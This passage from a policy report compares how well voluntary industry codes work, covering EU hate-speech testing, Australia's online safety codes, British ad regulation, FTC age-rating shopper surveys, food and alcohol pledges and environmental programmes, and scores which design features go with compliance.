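The official tests stopped after 2022. The Commission called off the 2023 round while it negotiated a new version of the code with the companies. An official told Michalon that the revision was the reason, while one of the testers said the Commission had not wanted to put "extra pressure" on the companies during the talks. The groups that had done the testing asked to join the negotiations, but the Commission kept them out.

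In January 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the revised code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The seven largest of its twelve signatory services now face the same yearly audits as under the disinformation code. But the review target is still only 50 percent, and the promise seems to have narrowed. The 2016 version covered valid notices in general, whereas the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes a commitment to review most notices from "monitoring reporters", the organisations that carry out the test.

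Those organisations tested the platforms from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Five services received relevant notices. INACH, the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the exercise, gives the testers' own figures in its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026).

| Service | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a trusted partner's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 17% |
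| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 67% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 35% |
| X | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | no data |

The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. That is hard to reconcile with INACH's figure of 20 percent for YouTube. Part of the difference may arise because INACH judged review times by whether the platform responded, so it missed any reviews that platforms did without responding. YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74 percent of its notices.

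Every tested service except X said a significant share of its cases was disputed or mistaken, often because the testers had used the wrong reporting channel. YouTube's result therefore depends heavily on which notices count and on whether a company has to tell the sender that it has reviewed a notice.

On Facebook and Instagram, trusted partners had less success than ordinary users in getting posts removed, the reverse of the usual pattern. The groups may have used the special channel mainly for posts that Meta had already refused to remove. It had also become less clear what counted as removal, because X often hid a post in one country while leaving it up elsewhere. Some groups could not tell whether a post had been taken down or only hidden from them.

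INACH said the results were considerably better than those of its own test a year earlier. The Commission warned that the method had changed too much to compare them with the 2016 to 2022 rounds. These figures therefore cannot show whether the new legal status had reversed the earlier decline.

### Australia: the power to reject a draft

The European code's easy target stayed in place because the companies had to agree to any change. Australia's Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, addresses this problem by letting the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reject codes that the industry drafts. Industry associations draft codes for eight sectors, such as social media, search engines and device makers, and the Commissioner decides whether each draft provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it does, she can register it, which makes it enforceable. If not,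 she can write a binding industry standard instead. Australia's abandoned misinformation bill would have given the media regulator similar powers.

The first codes dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. Six industry associations published drafts for comment and submitted them on 18 November 2022. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was not satisfied with the drafts. She gave the industry "a final opportunity" to improve them and reminded it that she could write standards herself, as iTnews reported in *eSafety rejects industry codes*.

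She made her decision on 31 May 2023 and announced it the next day. She approved five codes, for social media, internet providers, app stores, hosting services and equipment. She rejected two, one for "designated internet services", a broad group including websites, apps and online file storage, and one for "relevant electronic services", such as messaging, dating and online games. eSafety (2023) said that the draft for designated internet services lacked appropriate safeguards on matters of substantial relevance to the community.

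Inman Grant postponed her decision on the eighth code, for search engines, because it did not deal properly with generative AI. The industry had submitted its draft twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The associations rewrote the code, and she registered it that September.

The process took longer when eSafety refused a draft and had to write the replacement itself. It consulted on draft standards for the two remaining sectors until 21 December 2023, and the final standards took effect a year later.

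A second set of codes covers pornography and other age-restricted material. The Commissioner registered the last of these in September 2025, according to *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025).

| Rules | Took effect | Months after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| First five codes | December 2023 | 23 |
| Search engine code | March 2024 | 26 |
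| Standards for the two rejected sectors | December 2024 | 35 |
| Age-restricted material: search, hosting and internet providers | December 2025 | 47 |
| Age-restricted material: the other five sectors | March 2026 | 50 |

The first enforceable duties took nearly two years, which is slow given that the industry was supposed to write rules quickly because it knew its own services. The refusals then delayed rules for the two rejected sectors by another year. A regulator deciding whether to reject a draft has to weigh a year without rules against the risk of being stuck with a weak code for much longer.

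### Were the rejected drafts workable?

The industry had spent 17 months on the drafts, and the Commissioner accepted most of them. Communications Alliance (2023), one of the associations that wrote them, said the decision recognised the "substantial safeguards" in the accepted codes.

The main dispute over the other two codes was about scanning. eSafety wanted stronger commitments to detect known child abuse images, including on file storage and messaging services. Technology companies objected that scanning private files and messages would threaten everyone's privacy and security. This was a serious objection, and the final standards did not require companies to weaken encryption. Some of what the regulator wanted was difficult, but the industry's drafts were still inadequate, because a standard could make allowance for encrypted services and require more from the rest.

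The threat of a standard may also have improved later drafts. When the industry wrote its codes on age-restricted material, the two sectors that had failed in 2023 got theirs registered. By then the companies knew that the Commissioner would use her power. But the duties were different, and checking a user's age does not raise the same problems as scanning private messages, so this is weak evidence at best.

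Enforcement is at an early stage. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services people had used to make fake sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company blocked Australian users that November. The warning worked, but a small foreign website loses much less by withdrawing from Australia than Apple or Google would.

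## Advertising codes: complaints, undercover checks and company pledges

Codes for advertising and entertainment are mostly older than the online codes, and outsiders have tested some of them for longer. In 2000, American shops sold adult-rated video games to 85 percent of the underage shoppers sent by the government. Ten years later the figure was 13 percent, although no federal law required shops to refuse. American food companies also kept almost fully to a promise about what they would advertise to children, but that promise came to cover only a small part of the food advertising that children saw.

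### Britain's complaints system

The ASA dates from the early 1960s. A levy on advertising funds it, and a separate board manages the levy. Anyone can complain about an ad, and the ASA publishes its rulings. The public enforcers that back it include Trading Standards, Ofcom, the Gambling Commission and the medicines regulator.

In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the ASA and CAP, the industry committee that writes the code. Their work led companies to change or remove 22,383 ads.

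Complaints are a poor way to find some breaches, because a reader usually can't tell that a medical claim is false or that a brand paid for an influencer's holiday post. The ASA has moved much of its effort into looking for problems itself. This work took 5 percent of its resources in 2012 and 45 percent by the end of 2025, when complaints took 38 percent. In 2025 its software scanned nearly 60 million online ads, and staff reviewed those it flagged as possible breaches.

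The number of ads removed is weak evidence of how well advertisers behave. It was 33,903 in 2024, according to Gordons LLP's *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025), so it fell by about a third in a year. Advertisers may have improved, or the ASA may have carried out fewer mass removals. In the first half of 2025, only 197 of the ads changed or withdrawn were for anything other than prescription-only medicines, according to ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025), so one product category can apparently change the total a lot.

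The ASA's surveys of whole categories are more useful. It collected nearly 6,000 paid online alcohol ads in early 2025 and found that 96 percent appeared to follow the rules. But 48 percent of the ads it assessed for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, often because they did not clearly state the alcohol content. Influencers did much worse, properly labelling only 57 percent of their ads and leaving 34 percent with no label at all. The 57 percent was still better than the 35 percent the ASA found in 2021, though the earlier study covered only Instagram and the later one added TikTok.

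A large drinks company has a reputation to lose and politicians watching it, so it probably cares more about protecting trust in advertising than someone who posts a few paid photographs a year does.

Published rulings can affect companies that were not part of the case. In July 2025 the ASA banned an ad that named no drug but showed part of an injection pen and offered a discount on a "once-a-week" treatment. Other sellers could then see that such hints count as advertising a prescription-only medicine, which is banned when aimed at the public. After earlier rulings about airlines, the ASA monitored 140,000 ads and found five that broke the rules. The rulings may not explain that low number, because most airline ads may never have made the sort of claim they covered.

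The ASA enforced 97 percent of its formal investigations in the first half of 2025. But a campaign may be over by the time the ASA rules, so a company can comply fully after most of its audience has seen the ad. In 2024 the ASA used simulated users to check directly who was shown ads. Media services showed them ads 82,657 times, and in 133 of those cases an age-restricted ad wrongly reached a simulated child or a profile of no particular age. This is a low rate, though a simulated child may not browse much like a real one.

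The levy may be the system's weak point. The funding board is reworking its model because the advertising business has changed so much. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, has warned the industry, including the platforms, not to take its stake in self-regulation for granted.

### Teenagers at the till

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, tested age ratings without waiting for complaints. In eight surveys between 2000 and 2012, it sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops and cinemas without a parent to try to buy four kinds of product:

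- video games rated M, which the industry's Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) considers suitable for people aged 17 and over;
- tickets to R-rated films, which under-17s may see only with a parent or guardian;
- DVDs of R-rated films;
- music CDs with the industry's Parental Advisory Label for explicit content.

According to the FTC, the 2003 survey alone covered 899 theatres and stores in 39 states. The table shows the share of teenagers who succeeded, using figures from the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), FTC (2011) and the FTC's announcement of its 2012 results.

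| Survey | Games | Film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | no data | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | no data | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

The test had two advantages over the European hate speech tests. Cashiers could not tell which teenagers worked for the government, and testers only had to record whether the shop sold the product, not judge whether a post was illegal.

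Improvement took years. FTC (2001) reported that retailers had changed little since the first survey, even though film and game producers had made good progress on their own marketing. Producers write the ratings but depend on separate businesses, shops and cinemas, to turn children away.

### Why games improved more than music

Games and music started level at 85 percent. By 2009 the gap between them was 52 percentage points.

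The music industry's label warns parents about explicit content, but the industry declined to say that labelled music was unsuitable for any particular age. A shop that sold a labelled CD to a 14-year-old was therefore not breaking an industry rule, and the FTC was holding music shops to a standard the industry had not adopted.

But an age limit alone did not stop stores from selling to teenagers. In the 2010–11 survey, the retail chain Target sold M-rated games to 8 percent of the teenagers, R-rated DVDs to 61 percent and labelled CDs to 77 percent. The game and film ratings both set the age limit at 17, and presumably much the same cashiers sold both products. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but still sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent.

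The most likely explanation is that the game industry had built in checks on sales. In 2009 all eight major game retailers that the FTC asked had a policy against selling M-rated games to under-17s. At seven of them, the till prompted the cashier to ask for photo identification when scanning such a game. Most of the eight also belonged to an ESRB council that sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year. Among music retailers, only Kmart and Borders had an age policy for labelled CDs, and in 2009 they sold these CDs to teenagers as readily as their competitors did, so a written policy seems to have done little by itself. The ESRB also fined game companies that broke its advertising rules, but this put pressure on publishers and not directly on shops.

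Naming individual chains may also have helped. In 2009 the FTC singled out Toys "R" Us as the one game retailer that did much worse than the rest. It had sold to 44 percent of the teenagers. In the next survey it sold to 10 percent, but the FTC made only 31 attempts there, so luck could account for some of the change.

The threat of legislation is a less convincing explanation. The FTC supported voluntary action partly because the First Amendment's protection of free speech limited what the government could require. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, which made similar laws unlikely to survive. A year later shops were still refusing 87 percent of underage buyers. If they had been acting mainly to prevent a law, they might have become less strict, although a year is a short time in which to see that change.

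Results for music also improved between 2009 and 2012, without the checks that games had. The FTC's repeated publicity may be part of the reason. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, took credit for the results on games and DVDs, but it also told members in its *FTC Survey* that they could not become complacent.

### Ways around the till

The surveys measured shops' conduct, not their paperwork, by checking whether they refused to sell. They did not measure whether teenagers played fewer violent games or watched fewer violent films, and teenagers had several ways to get both without going through a cashier.

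In 2009 the FTC checked six retailers' websites and found that a child could buy an M-rated game on all of them with a gift card, which anyone could buy with cash. Most mobile games had no ESRB rating. Film studios could follow the rating system for the cinema release and then sell an "unrated" DVD, which sometimes restored scenes they had cut to get a milder rating. Among the twelve top-selling violent films of 2007 that came out in both versions, the unrated DVD outsold the rated one by about eight to one.

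The advertising rules had a different gap, because companies could follow them and still reach many teenagers. The ESRB banned television ads for M-rated games only on programmes where under-17s made up at least 35 percent of the audience. The FTC found very few violations, but it also found such ads on MTV shows where teenagers aged 12 to 17 were more than a quarter of the audience, which the rule allowed. The FTC had already reported in 2007 that all three industries generally followed their own rules on displaying ratings but still advertised some adult-rated products where many teenagers would see them.

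### Food pledges and the "child audience"

Food companies adopted a similar audience rule. In the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, launched in 2006, American companies promised to advertise only "healthier" products, or nothing, in media aimed at children under 12. By 2022 the initiative had 20 large members. It first counted a television programme as aimed at children if they made up at least 35 percent of the audience, and later lowered the threshold to 30 percent.

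Children also watch plenty of other television. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) used audience data to estimate how many food ads the average American child saw in a year. The table gives the paper's estimates for ages 6 to 11, using the 35 percent definition throughout.

| Ads seen per child | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
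| All food ads | 4,860 | 1,046 |
| All food ads on children's programmes | 1,745 | 52 |
| Members' ads | 2,868 | 462 |
| Members' ads on children's programmes | 1,293 | 27 |

Children's programmes accounted for 45 percent of the members' ads that these children saw in 2013, but only 6 percent by 2022. The pledge applied only to ads in those programmes, so a member could keep it perfectly while most of its ads that reached children were not covered. Lowering the threshold for a children's programme to a 20 percent child audience would not have helped much, because only 18 percent of the food ads seen by this age group would have been covered.

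The definition can exclude parts of channels that are obviously for children. In *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023) counted ads on whole children's channels, such as Nickelodeon, and found that the average child aged 6 to 11 saw 256 food and drink ads there in 2021, excluding restaurant ads. Powell and colleagues' comparable figure for children's programmes in 2022 was 33. Falling viewership probably explains some of the difference, but a programme made for children can still have a largely adult audience because there are many more adults than children.

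Children saw far fewer food ads in 2022, and the pledge may explain a little of the drop. They saw 84 percent fewer ads from members and 71 percent fewer from other companies. The overall drop probably happened mainly because children watched less traditional television. Between 2013 and 2016, children aged 6 to 11 saw 13 percent fewer food ads but watched 20 percent less television, so they saw more food ads per hour. The figures don't include ads that children saw online.

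### What counted as healthier food

On children's channels in 2021, 99.8 percent of the members' ads that children saw were for brands with products on the initiative's approved list, which is nearly perfect compliance by the code's own standard. For many ads, Jensen and colleagues could identify only the brand, so they assumed in the companies' favour that the advertised product was an approved one.

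They then compared the approved foods that companies advertised with the rest, using a British nutrition score from 0 to 100. British rules bar advertising a food to children if it scores 62 or lower. The median score was 47 for the advertised foods and 72 for the others. Yogurts made up 53 percent of the approved foods but only about 2 percent of the members' ads that children saw. Cereals made up 13 percent of the foods and 54 percent of the ads. The companies kept their promise but tended to advertise the less healthy products it allowed.

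How healthy the advertised products appear depends heavily on the nutrition standard. By American government guidelines, the share of cereal ads on children's programmes that were for unhealthy products fell from 98 percent in 2013 to 30 percent in 2022. Yet the approved cereals were still about 31 percent sugar in 2020, the same as in 2017. The American guidelines limit sugar per serving, while the British score uses amounts per 100 grams. A 40-gram bowl of cereal that is 31 percent sugar contains about 12 grams of sugar, just under the American limit of 13, but the same cereal can do badly on the British score.

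The initiative has, however, tightened its rules. At first each company chose its own nutrition criteria. Common criteria later replaced these, and the 2020 revision made them stricter. Afterwards, the approved yogurts and snacks contained less sugar, and water and milk were added to the approved list. Unhealthy products accounted for 95 percent of members' food and drink ads on children's programmes in 2013 and 51 percent in 2022. That is a substantial improvement, but the pledge applied only to children's programmes, and about half the ads there were still for products that failed an independent test.

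### What the reviews of food marketing rules found

*Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing of foods* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) examined 44 studies for the World Health Organization. The studies' measures were too different to combine into one estimate, so the reviewers counted how many results favoured public health. Most results for mandatory rules did, while most for voluntary pledges did not. Mandatory rules also tended to do better in the four studies that compared the two directly.

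Results also varied with the policies' age limits and nutrition criteria. Results on children's exposure to food marketing were favourable in six of the eight studies of policies that protected children over 12, but in seven of the 25 studies of policies with an age limit of 12 or lower. Where each company set its own nutrition criteria, four of 14 studies were favourable, compared with seven of 14 where companies shared criteria for each type of food.

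The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low. Their counting method is probably somewhat unfair to voluntary codes. Many of the studies compared companies that had signed a pledge with companies that had not, and found that signatories advertised more unhealthy food to children. But a company that sells a lot of sweets and sugary cereal has more reason to sign than one that sells healthier food, so signatories might advertise more unhealthy food than other companies even if signing had made them cut back.

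None of the 44 studies disclosed food industry funding, so the review cannot show whether industry-funded researchers reach more favorable conclusions than independent ones. In the American case, the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. A company that counts ads for approved brands finds that almost 100 percent pass, while an academic who measures the sugar and salt in similar ads finds that about half do.

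Making a rule mandatory does not fix a narrow definition. From 2007, Britain restricted television ads for unhealthy food around children's programmes. Ofcom found that children saw fewer of these ads in and around such programmes. But *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children* (Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2012) compared all the ads in one British region during a week before the restrictions and a week after, and Boyland and colleagues classed the result as no change in children's exposure.

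### Alcohol codes

American alcohol companies promise not to advertise where more than 28.4 percent of the audience is under 21. That was roughly the under-21 share of the US population at the 2010 census, so the pledge allows advertising on a programme whose audience has the same age mix as the country. *Harmful Marketing* adds that no independent body monitors or enforces the American codes, and that companies often disregard them.

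Studies of ad content have produced very different compliance rates. The ASA, which advertisers fund, found that 96 percent of online alcohol ads complied. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a systematic review, reports a study of a small sample of alcohol brands' Facebook ads, in which 82 percent broke at least one guideline in the industry's code. The two studies used different ads and different rules, so the gap doesn't prove that the ASA was lenient. But alcohol codes forbid things like linking drink to social success, and reasonable people will disagree about whether a picture of a cheerful party does that. Outsiders would need to assess the same ads to settle whether the ASA was lenient.

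Alcohol companies argue that they follow their codes, that they market only to adults, and that existing regulation is satisfactory. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations* found evidence against all three claims, and strong evidence against the idea that self-regulation works better than law. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* found no sound evidence either way on whether the codes affect how much people drink, and rejected an earlier review's criticism of self-regulation because its evidence did not support it.

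### Britain drops the audience test for food

Powell and colleagues concluded that governments should restrict food advertising by time of day, because so little of what children watch counts as children's television. Since January 2026, Britain has barred companies from advertising identifiable "less healthy" products on television between 5:30am and 9pm, or in paid online ads at any time. Parliament made the rules, and the industry's own complaints body, the ASA, applies them.

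The argument over definitions continued while the ASA and CAP prepared for the ban. Successive governments had meant to exempt ads that promote a brand without showing a particular product, but legal advice suggested that the law did not clearly do so, and CAP concluded that it would need to be more cautious. The government then delayed the start and changed the law to make the exemption explicit. A fast-food chain can therefore still advertise its name before 9pm if the ad shows no identifiable burger, although the older rules on advertising unhealthy food still apply. Firms with fewer than 250 employees are also exempt from the ban.

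## Which features of a code went with compliance

Companies were more likely to keep their promises when outsiders measured their conduct and when a regulator was already watching them closely. Research on industry codes supports this better than any other conclusion about how codes are designed, though most of that research concerns pollution and public health, not online content. There is less evidence on other features, and for some there are only individual cases.

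### Six features and a firm's incentives

Six features could plausibly affect whether companies comply:

- a duty specific enough to fail, meaning that someone could show that a company had broken it;
- a trigger the company does not control, such as a complaint from the public;
- measurement by outsiders;
- a cost for breach, such as a fine or expulsion;
- limits on rewriting the code or leaving it;
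- a legal backstop.

A simple model helps to explain why they might matter. Suppose a company gains c by breaking a promise. There is a probability p that somebody detects the breach. If so, the company pays a penalty F and suffers other losses R, such as lost customers. A company that cares only about money will comply when

c < p(F + R)

In an example with invented numbers, a platform would save $10 million by neglecting its promise to review reported posts. Nobody outside the company checks, so the chance of detection is 10 percent. The code has no fines, but a scandal would cost the platform $20 million in lost advertising. Its expected loss is 0.1 × (0 + 20), or $2 million, so it neglects the promise. If outside testers raise the chance of detection to 60 percent, the expected loss becomes $12 million and the platform complies even without a fine. Without the testers, the code would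 need a fine of more than $80 million to make the platform comply.

The platform may also be able to leave the code. If leaving would cost it $5 million in bad publicity but save it $10 million in compliance costs, it would rather leave than comply. The testers would then have driven it out of the code without improving its conduct. So for the platform to comply, c has to be less than both the cost of leaving and p(F + R). Being able to rewrite a promise has much the same effect as being able to leave. The platforms that dropped commitments before the first audits of the EU's disinformation code may have made a similar calculation.

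The other features fit the same model. A vague duty lowers p because a breach is harder to prove. A company that controls the trigger can prevent the duty from ever applying. A legal backstop can increase F, and it makes leaving the code less attractive if the law still applies to companies outside it.

Among other things, the model ignores that companies don't know p and that some managers want to do the right thing. The gain from a breach can also be so large that reasonable checks make no difference. If c were $1 billion in the example, it would take about $1.7 billion in penalties and other losses to deter the company, even with the testers in place. At the other extreme, c may be zero because the company promised something it was going to do anyway. It will then keep its promise whether or not anyone checks, so we can't learn anything about the code's design from its perfect record.

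### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the industry as a whole. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

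The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

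*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code worked by following 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, so the study did not need to rely on what members said under the code. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

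Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions no faster than non-members. Members' reductions were slower in the simpler analyses, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew from just 130 to 160 firms. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not help much, but weak evidence that it did harm.

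The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a reader who saw only the members' figures could have concluded that Responsible Care was a success. One possible innocent explanation for the members' poor results is that they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

Responsible Care lacked numerical targets, outside checks and penalties that anyone used. Because all three were missing, its failure can't show which mattered most. King and Lenox suggested that a code needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", but they offered this as a hypothesis and warned against drawing general conclusions from one programme.

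In a 2003 paper, Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied which companies joined four trade association programmes. Lenox drew on this line of research in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) to argue that codes without penalties tend to attract poor performers. These companies want the good reputation that comes with membership, and once they have it they have less reason to improve. A trade association can do little about this, because fines may breach competition law and a company that faces punishment can leave.

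By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's response in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Outside checks and watchful regulators

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of American environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms, to compare programmes with and without outside checks. Non-participants performed 7.7 percent better than participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). The gap was 24 percent where participants monitored themselves.

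Companies that joined were probably dirtier already, as they were with Responsible Care, rather than made dirtier by joining. Programmes without outside certification probably made it easy for such companies to join. The difference between the two gaps is still useful evidence for outside measurement, but it is not conclusive, because companies that agree to outside inspection may have been cleaner to begin with.

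Schemes that pay people to look after the environment show a similar pattern. *Drivers of PES effectiveness* (Saint-Cyr et al., 2023) analysed 110 studies of about 149 such schemes and found that regular third-party monitoring was strongly associated with success. Participants in these schemes are paid, so they may lose more from a bad inspection than a company that had signed an unpaid code would.

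Regulators can also provide the scrutiny. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to police themselves. Facilities followed through more often if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less often if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

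The result on threats fits poorly with the simple model, in which a bigger penalty should always help. Perhaps companies that commit under threat do only enough to make the threat go away, while those that volunteer are more likely to mean it. *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, a British government evidence review, similarly says that the threat of regulation can motivate companies to set up and improve codes, but that monitoring without explicit threats may improve results more. The review may rest partly on the same research, so it may add little independent evidence.

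Australia's misinformation code lacked the monitoring, though it had the threat, because the media regulator could not demand revealing data. The poor results for facilities with bad records are also discouraging, since those are the companies a code most needs to change.

### The threat of law

The widest comparison of voluntary schemes comes from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. Its 2015 report, *Using regulation as a last resort?*, scored 161 schemes from many industries on whether companies met the targets, whether the targets were ambitious and whether enough companies took part. Eighty-two percent of the schemes scored poorly on at least one of these measures. Among the schemes scored on meeting targets, 64 percent did poorly, generally missing most of their targets.

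All three scores matter because a scheme can do well on one and still achieve little. In the charity's example, half of an industry joins a scheme to cut pollution by 20 percent, and four-fifths of those companies meet the target. If all the other companies do nothing, the industry's pollution falls by only 8 percent.

Thirty-four percent of the schemes that ran alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, had no poor scores on anything the charity assessed, compared with 8 percent of the other schemes. Co-regulation also did better than self-regulation overall, but there was no significant difference between the two among British schemes.

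These figures are rough. The "other schemes" included some where the charity could not find out whether there was any legal pressure. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough data for all three scores, and some of the data came from the industries. For most schemes, the charity could not tell whether the scheme had caused the changes it saw. RSPB also campaigns for environmental law, so it had an interest in the result, though it published its scores for each scheme.

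It advised against voluntary schemes where the risks are serious, such as those that are irreversible or poorly understood. Catastrophic AI risks fit that description quite well. But the advice was a judgement about how much failure society can tolerate, and it was not tested on the 161 schemes.

Research on food recipes also favours law, though it mostly compares voluntary policies with binding rules rather than with codes backed by law. *The Impact of Non-Fiscal Mandatory and Voluntary Policies and Interventions* (2024), a systematic review, found that the countries most successful in getting manufacturers to change their recipes tended to combine several policies, including mandatory ones. In Chile, for example, the government introduced warning labels together with restrictions on advertising and sales, and manufacturers reduced sugar and salt. Evidence on binding rules is still scarce.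 *The effectiveness of mandatory v. voluntary food reformulation policies* (Gressier, Frost and colleagues, 2025) found 71 relevant studies, of which only twelve covered mandatory policies.

### Promises that cost nothing

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal for England, which invited companies and other organisations to sign pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, hoped it would achieve more than legislation, faster and at lower cost. It eventually had 776 partners.

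*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brought together the results of an independent evaluation. The researchers judged how many of the partners' reported actions were likely to have resulted from the Deal.

| Area | Share of reported actions likely due to the Deal |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

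Most of the other actions seemed to be under way already. One business participant expected that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

Industry had a lot of influence over the pledges. Sixteen of the 21 members of the group that oversaw the Deal represented major industries. Partners generally preferred to give customers information, which rarely changes what people eat or drink, and avoided more effective steps such as restricting their own marketing. Six health organisations refused to sign the alcohol part. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, the weak policies on offer, and the lack of clarity about what would happen to companies that broke their pledges.

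Some of the pledges were specific enough for outsiders to tell whether they had been kept. Alcohol companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80 percent of products on the shelf would carry labels with unit content, health guidelines and a warning about drinking in pregnancy. Anyone could check that by visiting shops. But the pledge covered only labels, and its precision does not make up for that lack of ambition.

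The evaluation had no comparison group and no baseline from before the Deal, so the percentages depend on the researchers' judgement about what companies would have done anyway. Better figures for this code, as for most others, would have required a record of what companies were doing before they signed.

### Scoring the content codes

The scores below cover nine codes for online content, advertising and entertainment. "Partly" includes cases where a breach brings bad publicity and cases where the law covers only some of the conduct in the code. A question mark means the evidence is missing or too weak to support a score.

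| Code | Specific duty | Outside trigger | Outside measurement | Cost for breach | Hard to rewrite or leave | Legal backstop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disinformation code, 2022 to mid-2025 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Incomplete reports; effect on conduct unknown |
| EU hate speech code, 2016–2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Notices reviewed within a day rose from 40% to 90%, then fell to 64% |
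| Australian misinformation code | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Effect on conduct unknown |
| Australian online safety codes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early to judge |
| British code for posters and online ads | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 96% of alcohol ads complied, but influencers properly labelled only 57% of ads |
| US game ratings in shops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Sales to underage shoppers fell from 85% to 13% |
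| US music labels in shops | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Sales to underage shoppers fell from 85% to 47% |
| US food advertising pledges | Yes | Partly | Partly | ? | No | No | Almost full compliance, but the pledges covered few of the ads children saw |
| US alcohol advertising codes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | ? | Companies often disregard them (weak evidence) |

The largest lasting improvement in compliance was in video game sales, where no law required it. This may be partly because complying cost shops little. A shop that turned away a 15-year-old lost a single sale, and might still make it if the teenager came back with a parent. The case shows that companies will sometimes comply without a legal requirement, but it is weak evidence of what they will do when compliance is expensive.

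Games and music are also the best comparison for judging the effect of a specific duty, because only games had an age limit. But game retailers had their own checks on sales, so the age limit can explain only part of the difference in compliance. Music sales to teenagers fell too, which suggests that outside measurement may have some effect even without a clear rule.

These features don't easily explain the hate speech code's record, because they hardly changed while its results rose and then fell. Outsiders kept testing, and the 24-hour duty stayed the same. Perhaps a bad result was embarrassing in 2016 but much less so by 2022, when the tests were familiar and nobody had suffered for failing one. In the model, that would be a fall in R. If this is right, publicity can substitute for a penalty for a few years, but a code's designers shouldn't expect the effect to last.

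As the food pledges show, a duty can be specific enough to fail and still be drawn so narrowly that failure is unlikely.

Strong codes are rare, which limits what we can learn by comparing them. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (2024), a review of policies against diseases such as cancer and diabetes, included 27 self-regulatory codes, nearly all on food or alcohol. Thirteen had partial monitoring, through complaints or annual reports. Seven had some form of enforcement, but it either went unused or involved little more than asking companies to withdraw ads or publishing offenders' names.

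### Why the features are hard to separate

Governments usually add several features to a code at once, as when the EU's disinformation code gained legal status and yearly audits together. If companies' conduct improves, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Researchers have the same problem with older codes. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes. They say that earlier research was inconclusive partly because most studies looked at a single programme and so could not compare designs.

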